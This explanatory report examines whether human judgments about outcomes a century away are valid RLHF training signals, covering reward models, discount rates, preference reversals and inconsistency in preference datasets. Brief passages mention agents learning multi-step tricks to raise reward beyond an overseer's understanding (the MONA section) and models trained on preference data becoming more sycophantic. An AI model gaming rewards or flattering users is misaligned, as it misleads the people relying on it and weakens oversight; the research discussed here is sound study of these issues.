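# Whether human judgments about very long horizons can serve as a valid training signal for AI

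## How do human judgments train AI systems, and which of them concern the distant future?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments. It suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define exactly, such as a clear explanation or a tactful letter. A person compares two outputs and marks the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to build a statistical model of what people prefer, then use that model to train the system. RLHF became widely known with the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022, and it remains part of how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots.

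Most of these judgments concern something the person can inspect on the spot, but a few concern the distant future. An answer about where to bury nuclear waste, for example, is good or bad partly because of its effects on people not yet born. At a very long horizon, meaning beyond a human lifetime (about 100 years or more), no one who gives a judgment will live to learn whether it was right. Whether such judgments are coherent and informed enough to train on depends partly on where they enter the training process and what the person is judging.

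### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard training method dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers begin with a model that has learned only to continue text from the web. They train it on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions.

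Next, developers collect preference data, which records which of two or more options people, called evaluators, judged better. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts (the text users give the model), with competing answers to each. They trained a reward model on this data. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single numerical score for how good an answer is.

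In the last stage, the language model generates answers to another batch of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much, because the score only approximates what people want, and hard enough optimisation will produce bad answers that score well.

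Evaluators do not read most of the answers that the reward model scores in that last stage. The model extends their choices to cases they never considered, and it will score an answer about the year 2150 even if its training data contained nothing similar.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

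P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give each a 50% chance. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. Training infers the scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to that choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if the evaluator picked B. The algorithm then adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If 73 evaluators in 100 choose A, the scores settle about one point apart. This method treats each choice as a noisy report of a preference, an assumption that is open to doubt.

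RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Lambert describes later recipes, such as the one for Tülu 3, an open model. That recipe used about a million preference pairs and then a further round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers have put a growing share of their computing power into this last kind of training. But no program can check consequences a century away, so training on those still depends on somebody's judgment.

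### Three things called "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" to mean the length of a task, a setting in reinforcement learning, or how far in the future the consequences being judged lie. Only the last meaning matters for the question here, but it is easy to confuse with the other two.

Task length is how long a system works before it finishes, which is separate from how long its output matters. A coding agent may work all day on a program that its user discards within the week, while a one-sentence recommendation on waste storage may matter for thousands of years.

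The setting inside reinforcement learning is the discount factor, written γ. An agent that takes many actions in a row collects a reward r at each step, and the algorithm maximises the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. The arithmetic is the same as in an economist's discounting, but the steps are moves in the training environment, and a hundred of them may cover a few seconds of simulated time. The factor also has a purely technical use, since it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this machinery to control theory, where engineers steer physical systems toward goals that they can state exactly. Human preferences, they point out, drift over time and come with no such statement.

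In RLHF, the discount factor γ is usually 1. Each prompt gets one answer, and the whole answer gets one score, so there is nothing to discount. Setting γ to 1 is therefore not a decision to weigh the year 2126 equally with tomorrow. Any weight the trained model gives to 2126 must come from the evaluators' scores or from something else in its training, such as the text it first learned from.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shows how much the algorithm's horizon can differ from the evaluator's. The agent maximises each step's reward without planning for later rewards. An overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. This method is meant to stop the agent from learning multi-step tricks that raise its reward in ways the overseer cannot follow. However, the rewards reflect only as much foresight as the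 overseer has.

### Where the distant future enters

Judgments about the distant future most ordinarily enter training through ratings of advice. A user asks whether a country should bury its nuclear waste in a permanent repository or keep it in casks above ground, the model gives two answers, and an evaluator picks one. The method is standard, but such questions are probably rare in training data. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that people use Claude overwhelmingly for routine work, such as coding and analysis. Training data should look broadly similar to this usage, because developers pick training prompts to represent the tasks a model should do well. The dataset sizes that Lambert reports aren't broken down by subject, so any estimate of the share of century-scale questions is a guess.

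Even when a question about the distant future does come up, the evaluator compares two pieces of text. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. An evaluator comparing two answers about waste storage may well prefer the one that reads better.

Evaluators also give their ratings early. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and users' well-being, observes that preference labels come from single sessions and that developers rarely measure longer-run outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) also finds that existing methods consider only immediate preferences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects a rating right after a conversation with a chatbot and asks for another once the user seems to have acted on the advice, for example by booking the trip.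 Over two weeks, eight people produced 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Trust ratings changed, mostly downward, and participants attributed this to having checked the answers against other sources. With only eight participants, the study is little more than a proof of concept. "Long-term" in this line of work also means days or months in the life of one user, who is still there to give a second rating, and nothing similar is possible for consequences in 2126.

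Written principles let human judgments influence training more broadly, because one sentence can affect an enormous number of answers. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Here the human judgment comes earlier, from a small group of writers deciding what an answer should respect instead of many evaluators comparing answers.

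Askell and colleagues want to avoid catastrophes that make the world's "long-term prospects much worse", and they ask Claude to give due weight to how bad unrecoverable situations are. Their eight factors for weighing a potential harm include its probability, its severity and reversibility, and the number of people affected, but not when it would occur. A model trained on that list therefore gets no direct guidance on whether a harm in 2126 counts for less than the same harm next year.

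OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has less to do with the distant future. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The guidance for models that act in the world favours reversible steps, and a model can often follow it without any view of the next century.

Two leading developers publish principles of this kind, which address the distant future only in general terms. Using approval of plans as a training signal is less established. *MONA* is a research proposal, though the need for something like it grows as agents take on longer projects. The most similar method in common use is the process reward model, which scores the steps in a chain of reasoning. Its labels record whether each step is correct, not what would happen if someone acted on it.

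Direct comparison of outcomes would be the cleanest source of judgments about the future, but it seems to be the rarest in training. In the training recipes that Lambert describes, evaluators compare answers, never states of the world. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did compare outcomes on a large scale, forcing a choice between two described states of the world, but its respondents were 23 language models, not people. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The team then retrained a model toward the preferences of a citizens' assembly, with language models playing the citizens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between sooner and later rewards. Claude models never took the long-term option at horizons under ten years and took it about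 99% of the time at ten. Results like these show what models choose after training, but not which data taught them to choose it.

### What a judgment about the future contains

However it enters training, a judgment about a distant outcome has three parts: a forecast of what will follow from each option, a valuation of how good or bad that result would be for whoever is alive to experience it, and a weight for when it occurs, which may be 1 at every date (no discounting). Even modest cases involve a forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished course of action by imagining how it will likely turn out, and that standard reward models leave this out.

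A simple choice can isolate how much weight a person gives to when lives are saved. A government can fund one of two programmes. Programme A saves 100 lives now, and Programme B saves 200 lives in 100 years. Both are certain to work, and the people differ only in when they live. Someone who gives all dates the same weight will choose B.

The usual way to give later dates less weight is exponential discounting, in which the weight falls by a constant proportion each year:

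weight = e^(−rate × years)

Programmes A and B are equally good when 200 × e^(−100 × rate) = 100, where the rate is the discount rate. Solving for the rate gives ln 2 / 100, or about 0.69% a year. Someone should choose B if their discount rate is lower than this and A if it is higher.

| Discount rate per year | Weight after 100 years | Programme B, in present lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 200 |
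| 0.5% | 0.61 | 121 |
| 0.69% | 0.50 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 74 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 10 |

Differences in the discount rate that look trivial over a year or two can decide the ranking over a century. At 3%, a rate that would barely affect a decision about next summer, programme B would have to save about 2,000 people to match programme A. If the rate is constant, only the gap between the two dates affects the ranking, so the programmes would still tie at 0.69% if both were delayed by 50 years.

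A discount rate can reflect several reasons for giving later benefits less weight. People may think a later benefit might never arrive, which is part of the forecast. With money, they may expect later recipients to be richer and need it less, which is part of the valuation. Pure time preference is giving an outcome less weight only because it is later. The A and B example rules out the other reasons by stipulation. Real questions seldom do, and when they do, evaluators may not accept the stipulation.

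Suppose three evaluators choose programme A over programme B for different reasons. The first gives all dates equal weight but thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a later government will abandon B, which gives B a 37% chance of lasting the century and an expected 73 lives. The second trusts B completely but thinks a government owes more to the citizens who pay for it than to strangers, and counts each stranger as 0.4 of a citizen. The third has a pure time preference of 1% a year. The preference data record the same choice for all three.

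A law that made programme B impossible to abandon would separate the evaluator who fears abandonment from the one with the time preference. The first should then switch to B, by 200 lives to 100, while the other two evaluators should stay with A. Varying B's date would not separate them, because a steady yearly risk of abandonment and a steady discount rate reduce B's value with delay in almost the same way. A reward model fitted to the evaluators' original choices has no basis for predicting who would switch. Asking separately about the forecast, the valuation and the date would provide that basis, but the standard recipe records only which option each evaluator chose.

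## What makes a judgment a valid training signal?

The three evaluators who chose programme A had reasons. A fourth with no opinion might have clicked on A just to reach the next question, and that choice would look the same in the preference data. A developer needs to know whether such choices measure anything before deciding how to combine them.

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability from validity. An answer is reliable if the same person gives it again under the same conditions, and valid if it reflects what the people using it think it reflects. An evaluator who always clicks on the first programme listed is perfectly reliable as long as programme A stays at the top, but those clicks carry no information about lives or dates.

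Nobody can observe validity directly, so most tests look for inconsistency. Researchers ask an evaluator for the same judgment in two ways that should produce the same answer. If the answers differ, something besides the evaluator's preference shaped at least one of them. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because a consistent bias could also produce them.

### Six tests of the choice between A and B

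Suppose an evaluator must choose between programme A, which saves 100 lives now, and programme B, which saves 200 lives in 100 years, both with certainty. The simplest test of the judgment's validity is whether it is stable over time. An evaluator who has learned nothing new should choose the same programme a few weeks later. Even ordinary preference data is only moderately stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. Judgments of "slightly better" were stable 59% of the time, and judgments of "much better" 74%.

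A valid judgment also shouldn't depend on how the question is worded. A question can describe B as saving 200 people in 2126, or A as leaving 200 people to die in 2126. The facts are the same, so a different choice would be a framing effect. On routine rating tasks, people's judgments mostly meet this requirement. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten evaluators rated 650 items under reworded instructions, and their agreement stayed at about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

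The elicitation method shouldn't matter either. Instead of choosing between A and B, an evaluator can fill in how many lives B would have to save to be as good as A. Someone who writes 150 should choose B when it saves 200. People failed this test badly in an experiment described in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*. Given two road-safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the life-saving programme. Ratings of chatbot answers have a similar problem. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), scores that people gave to two answers side by side conflicted with scores given to each answer alone in 58% of 500 comparisons.

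Testing for transitivity requires a third option, so suppose programme C saves 140 lives in 50 years. An evaluator who prefers B to C and C to A should prefer B to A. If they choose A over B instead, their preferences are circular, and no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. This failure may be fairly rare. Slovic reports that when people chose one gamble but put a higher price on another, only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% came from the switch between choosing and pricing.

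To test whether an evaluator is sensitive to numbers, we can raise option B from 200 lives saved in a century to 200,000, while option A stays at 100 lives saved today. An evaluator who still chooses A only because of the delay must be discounting future lives by more than 7.6% a year. Anyone who discounts that steeply should also prefer 100 lives today to 200 lives in ten years, which a follow-up question can check. An evaluator who chooses the 200 lives in ten years but rejects the 200,000 in a century is probably not using the number at all.

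Time consistency is the hardest of the six to test. If both programmes are delayed by 50 years, A saves 100 lives in 2076 and B saves 200 in 2176. A time-consistent evaluator who ranks B higher today will still do so in 2076, when A's lives are immediate. Few evaluators will still be available in 2076, so the practical substitute is to ask them today to rank the programmes with and without the delay and see whether the ranking changes. This works only if their way of weighing delay would stay the same for 50 years.

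### Valid for which purpose?

An evaluator who passed all six tests would have a settled preference. Whether a developer should train on it depends on what the developer is trying to capture, which could be what evaluators want now, what they would want after idealized deliberation (with more information, time and discussion), or what is good, whether or not anyone wants it.

Suppose 100 evaluators all choose A and pass every test. Their answers are a valid measure of what they now want. But suppose 60 of them chose A because they didn't believe a programme could survive for a century, and would switch to B after reading how the law protects it. On reflection, the vote would be 60 to 40 for B. And if the date of a death makes no moral difference, which philosophers dispute, B is better even if all 100 would never switch. If both assumptions hold, the original answers are wrong about what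 the evaluators would want on reflection and about which option is better.

Real preference data shows something like this split. For the PRISM data set, people from 75 countries described how they wanted an AI to behave and then scored chatbot answers. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) called back 530 of them for *PRISM-X*, and 92% still agreed with their own descriptions. In blind comparisons of four models, these returning participants picked one trained on everybody's pooled scores 28.5% of the time and the same model without that training 22% of the time, so the data worked as a guide to what people like.

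Training on those scores also made the models more sycophantic, more eager to act like a friend, and wordier. Participants rewarded all three traits, and each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Presumably few people would say on reflection that they want longer answers for their own sake, and flattery could harm users over time. But Kirk and colleagues did not measure long-term harm, so we don't know how much what participants liked differed from what was good for them.

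People who rate a chatbot's tone at least know what they enjoy, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what will happen to other people in 2126. A data set of judgments about the distant future could therefore record evaluators' wishes perfectly and still be a poor guide to what would be good for the people affected.

### Answers without opinions

Even the modest target of matching what evaluators now want assumes that they have preferences. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. From one interview to the next, about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side of a typical issue, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

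Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had simply been changing their minds, the four-year answers should have matched less well. Converse concluded that some people held firm views while many others were answering more or less at random. Survey researchers call these random answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers because someone asked. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on the most abstract issue, whether to leave things like housing and electric power to private business.

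*The Difference between Attitudes and Nonattitudes in the Mass Public* tests a rival explanation, that the questions were poor. A vague question can draw unstable answers even from people with firm views. Converse's partial reply was that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same standard question about it, so the wording was clear enough for those who cared.

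A constructed preference falls between a firm view and no view. A person forms it while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. In an example from Slovic, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years. But when the same people named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, they priced the later one higher 75% of the time. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, so the delay counts for less than in a choice.

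Under exponential discounting, the two payments are equally good at a discount rate of about 13% a year. Most of the choices imply a higher rate, and most of the prices imply a lower one. Neither answer is careless, but they can't both reveal the person's discount rate. Answers can differ widely even when no delay is involved. *Invariance violations and mental accounting procedures in riskless matching* (1995) found that formally equivalent questions about trading money for convenience elicited values for an hour ranging from $10.50 to $61.28.

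### What happens in real preference data?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers have spent years on how to combine evaluators' answers and very little time checking whether those answers reflect preferences. They sort answers into four types that call for different treatment.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
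|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task required an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations the question brought to mind | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen evaluators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

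Their diagnostics are mostly versions of the tests above. Unstable answers to a repeated question suggest non-attitudes, and answers that change with wording suggest constructed preferences. Two other checks are reversing the order of the options and comparing an evaluator's answers across questions about the same value. None of these checks catches a consistent misunderstanding. If one evaluator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while answering different questions.

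Ghafouri and colleagues applied the diagnostics to two existing data sets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 1,500 people's scores for 68,371 chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found that 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent. In a check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

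The PRISM rates are unreliable because they come from pairs matched by prompt, and the answers could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure, only 65 involved the same answer, and the rest may have deserved different scores. The best evidence of inconsistency is 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One evaluator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

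The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers had asked whether the content gave anyone a plausible basis for a preference. The cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being unstable.

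PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the team judged to make the same request in different words. Even so, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an evaluator gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

To test whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of evaluators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The team then simulated panels of five evaluators, who decided by majority whether each prompt scored above 50. According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority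 verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Both headline figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' means, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6. The 18.6% seems to combine two counts from the appendix. Of 150 prompts, 17 flipped when panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. Removing the inconsistent evaluators flipped only the first 17, or about 11%.

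The measure of inconsistency may also count some good judgment as inconsistency. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so one theme can include both mild and severe requests. An evaluator who carefully tells them apart will show more variation than one who marks them all as severe. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

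Even with these caveats, the finding is a problem for standard practice, because results can shift by several points, or the verdict on one prompt in nine can change, depending on which evaluators happen to be on the panel. The team also found no easy way to screen evaluators in advance, since age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Does averaging solve the problem?

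Individual answers can be noisy as long as their errors are random and there are enough of them. If each rating equals the evaluator's true view plus an independent random error of typical size σ, the error in the average of n ratings is about σ/√n. With a typical error of 30 points per rating, the average of 100 ratings has an error of about 3 points. Similarly, random clicks shrink a majority for programme A but don't tend to reverse it.

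If a question's wording adds b points to everyone's rating, the average settles on the true view plus b. A larger sample makes that average more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Averaging cancelled evaluators' errors on one pair of reworded prompts in PluriHarms, but may not have on another. The first pair asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, and the second was the reactor pair. Individuals were about equally erratic on both. 22% of evaluators gave the two app prompts scores more than 30 points apart, and 24% did so for the reactor prompts. But the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3 for the app prompts, compared with 79.6 and 64.7 for the reactor prompts. A single researcher judged the reactor prompts to be equivalent, so some of that 15-point gap may reflect a real difference between them. Averaging more scores won't remove whatever part of the gap comes from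 wording.

Groups of evaluators can agree closely and still share a bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its preference data into random halves, which agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. The pooled result is therefore reproducible, but both halves were based on the same questions, so they would also share any bias the questions introduced. Evaluators in PRISM-X shared a bias too, a preference for long answers, and it passed to the trained model.

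*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the question evaluators answered, to steer them toward the assumptions of a particular reward model. The resulting data produced near-optimal behaviour more often than data from a neutral question. This helps when the designer already knows what optimal behaviour is, as in a test environment, but there is no agreed answer to steer toward for A and B.

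Developers could give different evaluators different wordings, which would at least reveal whether the wording affects their answers. But the average answer would still depend on which wordings the developers included. Detecting random answers is cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

### Why judgments about distant outcomes may be weak

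Judgments about the next century probably fall toward the weak end of this scale. In Converse's data, people's answers were less stable on issues further from their lives, such as foreign aid, than on closer ones, such as jobs. The effects of a waste repository in 2126 are more remote than either. Slovic argues that people construct preferences mainly when a decision is important, complex and unfamiliar, which describes most century-scale questions. Experimenters eventually eliminated preference reversals between gambles, but they needed repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Evaluators can practise judging outcomes in 2126, but they will never get feedback from those outcomes.

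If this is right, averaging may well leave the errors in place. In PRISM, three of the four unstable ratings of value-laden content were constructed preferences, one was genuine but unsettled, and none was a non-attitude. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people asked about distant lives will respond to whatever the question emphasises. Li and colleagues also found that direct, imminent dangers raised harm ratings more than indirect and institutional ones, so evaluators may lean the same way when a harm is far away.

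But someone who believes that every life counts equally, whenever it is lived, can answer the A and B question without constructing a preference, and would choose B whatever the wording or method. Someone who has thought hard about climate change or nuclear waste might also choose B consistently, just as the voters who cared about an issue gave Converse steady answers. How many evaluators are like this is an empirical question.

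The hypothesis is that people's judgments about outcomes a century away are less stable than their judgments about present ones, depend more on how the question is worded and how the judgment is elicited, and depend less on the number of lives at stake. The hypothesis would be wrong if people ranked programmes with outcomes a century away as consistently as they rank programmes that save lives this year.

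## Are people consistent when they trade sooner against later in their own lives?

Most of what researchers know about how people weigh time comes from questions about their own money, such as whether they would rather have $100 now or $120 in a month. These questions are much easier than the choice between programmes A and B, because money is familiar, the wait is short, and the person answering is the one who gets paid. If people are inconsistent even on these questions, there is little reason to expect their judgments about 2126 to be more consistent.

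The benchmark for consistency is exponential discounting, which became the standard model in economics after Paul Samuelson set it out in 1937. It requires a person to apply the same discount rate to all delays and amounts, and to both gains and losses. Samuelson called the assumption that people behave this way "completely arbitrary", but the formula was simple and economists adopted it. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the evidence in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* and concluded that virtually every assumption of the model had failed in at least some situations.

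### Falling discount rates

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year or ten years to make waiting as good as getting $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. These imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so the rate falls steeply as the delay grows.

Psychologists usually describe this pattern with a hyperbolic formula:

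value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 0.02 a day. Then $120 in 30 days is worth 120 / (1 + 0.02 × 30) = $75 today, and the person takes an immediate $100 instead. Now put both payments back by a year. The $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.02 × 365) = $12.0, the $120 is worth 120 / (1 + 0.02 × 395) = $13.5, and the person plans to wait for the larger sum. That plan holds until the smaller payment is 100 days away, when both are worth $33.3. After that, the $100 looks better.

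Switching from the later reward to the sooner one without learning anything new is a failure of time consistency. An exponential discounter would never switch, because a 30-day wait always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Frederick and colleagues cite several experiments in which people showed the hyperbolic pattern, for example by preferring $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Pigeons show a similar pattern when choosing between food rewards.

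The hyperbola fits these answers better than an exponential curve, but it can still be badly wrong at long delays. The table shows both curves fitted to Thaler's one-month answer and extended to longer delays.

| Delay | Median answer | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 1 year | $50 | $75 | $474 |
| 10 years | $100 | $615 | about $15 quadrillion |

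The discount rate may also stop falling at longer horizons. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies, longer horizons went with lower rates, but only because of the studies with very short horizons. Among studies with average horizons above a year, the correlation was almost exactly zero. This fits quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the version of the model that many economists prefer, which cuts the value of everything that isn't immediate by one fixed proportion and then applies a constant rate. The fixed cut is the same for next year and next century, so it doesn't affect a choice between 2076 and 2176.

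### One person, many rates

Even over the same delay, people discount small sums at higher rates than large ones. In another part of Thaler's study, respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, a rate of 139%. For $250 now, the equivalent was $350 in a year (34%), and for $3,000 it was $4,000 (29%).

People also discount losses less than gains. Thaler asked respondents to imagine a traffic fine they could pay now or up to three years later. The answers implied much lower discount rates than answers to his questions about receiving money. In many later experiments, a substantial share of people preferred to pay at once, even though waiting would have cost them nothing.

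People also value the same delay differently depending on when they originally expected to receive something. In a 1988 experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected to receive a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year.

People are more patient when a question gives a calendar date instead of a delay. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, compared questions that gave a delay ("in six months") with questions that gave the corresponding date ("on October 17"). Discount rates were markedly lower with dates, and they fell less as the delay grew. An earlier version of the work, Read, Orsel and colleagues (2004), describes four experiments that found the effect both when people chose between payments and when they filled in an amount. Researchers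 are still investigating the cause, and Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting*, look for it in how people perceive time. A question about the distant future has to use one wording or the other, so choosing "in 2126" over "in 100 years" could change people's answers even though the two mean the same thing.

People discount more in total when an interval is divided into parts. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) tested this in three experiments. In the version that Frederick and colleagues describe, people answered questions about a 24-month interval and about the three eight-month intervals within it. The three short intervals together produced more discounting than the long one, while the rate was about the same for each. Thaler's ten-year question may therefore have produced a low rate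 because people discount a stretch of time less when it is undivided, rather than because they care less about delays that start later.

If the same thing happens over a century, the total discount could depend heavily on how the question divides up the time. Someone who is asked about one decade at a time and takes 20% off for each has taken off 89% after ten decades. The same person might take off far less if asked about the whole century at once.

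Finally, people often prefer things to get better over time, whereas a positive discount rate implies that they should want to put the worst off. In a study by Gretchen Chapman, 82% to 92% of people preferred headaches that eased over time to headaches that worsened, with the total pain held equal. This was true for sequences lasting from an hour to 20 years.

This preference for improvement can disappear when the question doesn't present the options as a sequence. When asked whether they would like dinner at a fine French restaurant in one month or in two, most people chose one month. A second group chose between the same two dates, but with dinner at home in the other month, and most of them wanted the French dinner second. Most people in both groups would probably have eaten at home in the other month anyway.

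### How wide is the range of answers?

Frederick and colleagues tabulated 42 studies that estimated discount rates. The yearly rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and the range had not narrowed over more than two decades of research. Much of this spread has little to do with time preference. For example, people may doubt that a later payment will arrive. Money can also earn interest, so someone whose bank savings earn 4% has no financial reason to take $100 today over $150 in a year, though people often do.

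Some of the spread comes from how people are asked. In an online experiment with 316 attentive participants, just under half imagined that their city could pay each citizen $300 now or a different amount in one, ten or 50 years. The rest considered losses instead of gains. In both groups, some people chose between pairs of amounts, while others filled in the later amount equivalent to $300 now, a task called matching. Choosing produced higher discount rates, particularly for gains. In a follow-up with other participants and slightly different delays, matching produced the higher rates.

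The likely reason for the switch is the range of amounts on offer. The choices went up to $85,000 in the first experiment but only to $10,000 in the second. Seeing an offer of $85,000 probably makes it seem reasonable to want thousands of dollars for waiting a year. A comparison with an earlier experiment on the same pool of volunteers supports this explanation. When the later payments ranged only from $230 to $410, the median person treated $100 now as equal to about $128 in a year. With the wide range, it was about $259. The effect also carried over to the matching task, where people who had already made the choices gave higher discount rates.

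The answers are still informative. Discount rates from the follow-up's choices had an average correlation of about 0.18 with real behaviour, such as smoking and paying off credit cards, compared with about 0.10 for rates from matching. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that people have some stable level of patience, and that the way they are asked raises or lowers how much of it they show.

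The anomalies also appear outside American laboratories. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested five of them on 13,629 people in 61 countries, with amounts scaled to local incomes. For example, an American participant might choose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and then between $500 in one year and $550 in two. All five anomalies appeared in every country, and differences between countries explained at most 8% of the variation in who showed them.

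But only 54% of participants showed any anomaly. The most common was discounting gains more than losses (40%). Far fewer people were more patient with large sums (14%) or discounted an interval more when it was divided (11%). The test used only a few two-way choices, so it probably missed inconsistencies too small to change a choice. The team also dropped almost half of the original responses, many because people had rushed, left the survey unfinished or failed an attention check. Evaluators who answered that carelessly would presumably have looked less consistent than the people who remained.

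In this study, people could be consistent without being patient. High inflation was associated with steeper discounting but with fewer anomalies of most types, because people who always take the money now never contradict themselves.

All of these choices were hypothetical, as any choice about the next century must be. This may matter less than it seems, because Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, reports that two recent meta-analyses, one on general impatience and the other on the extra pull of immediate rewards, found no difference between real and hypothetical rewards. Economists still prefer to pay people where they can.

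### Are the inconsistencies mistakes?

Frederick and colleagues doubt that people are consistent when they trade sooner against later. People who fall for a logical fallacy will often admit the error when someone points it out, but people who discount $10 more steeply than $1,000 generally stand by both answers. The gap between the two discount rates even grew when the same people judged both amounts in close succession, though people trying to be consistent would have narrowed it. In another experiment, people preferred a rising salary to a falling one with the same total, even after researchers explained that the falling salary, with sensible saving, would let them spend more every year.

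Sometimes, though, people try to protect themselves from their own impatience. When executive students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness, many chose deadlines before the end of term, even though they could have made everything due on the last day without penalty. Presumably they expected to procrastinate and didn't want to. These students endorsed the patient plan, which matters for anyone trying to infer values from inconsistent choices.

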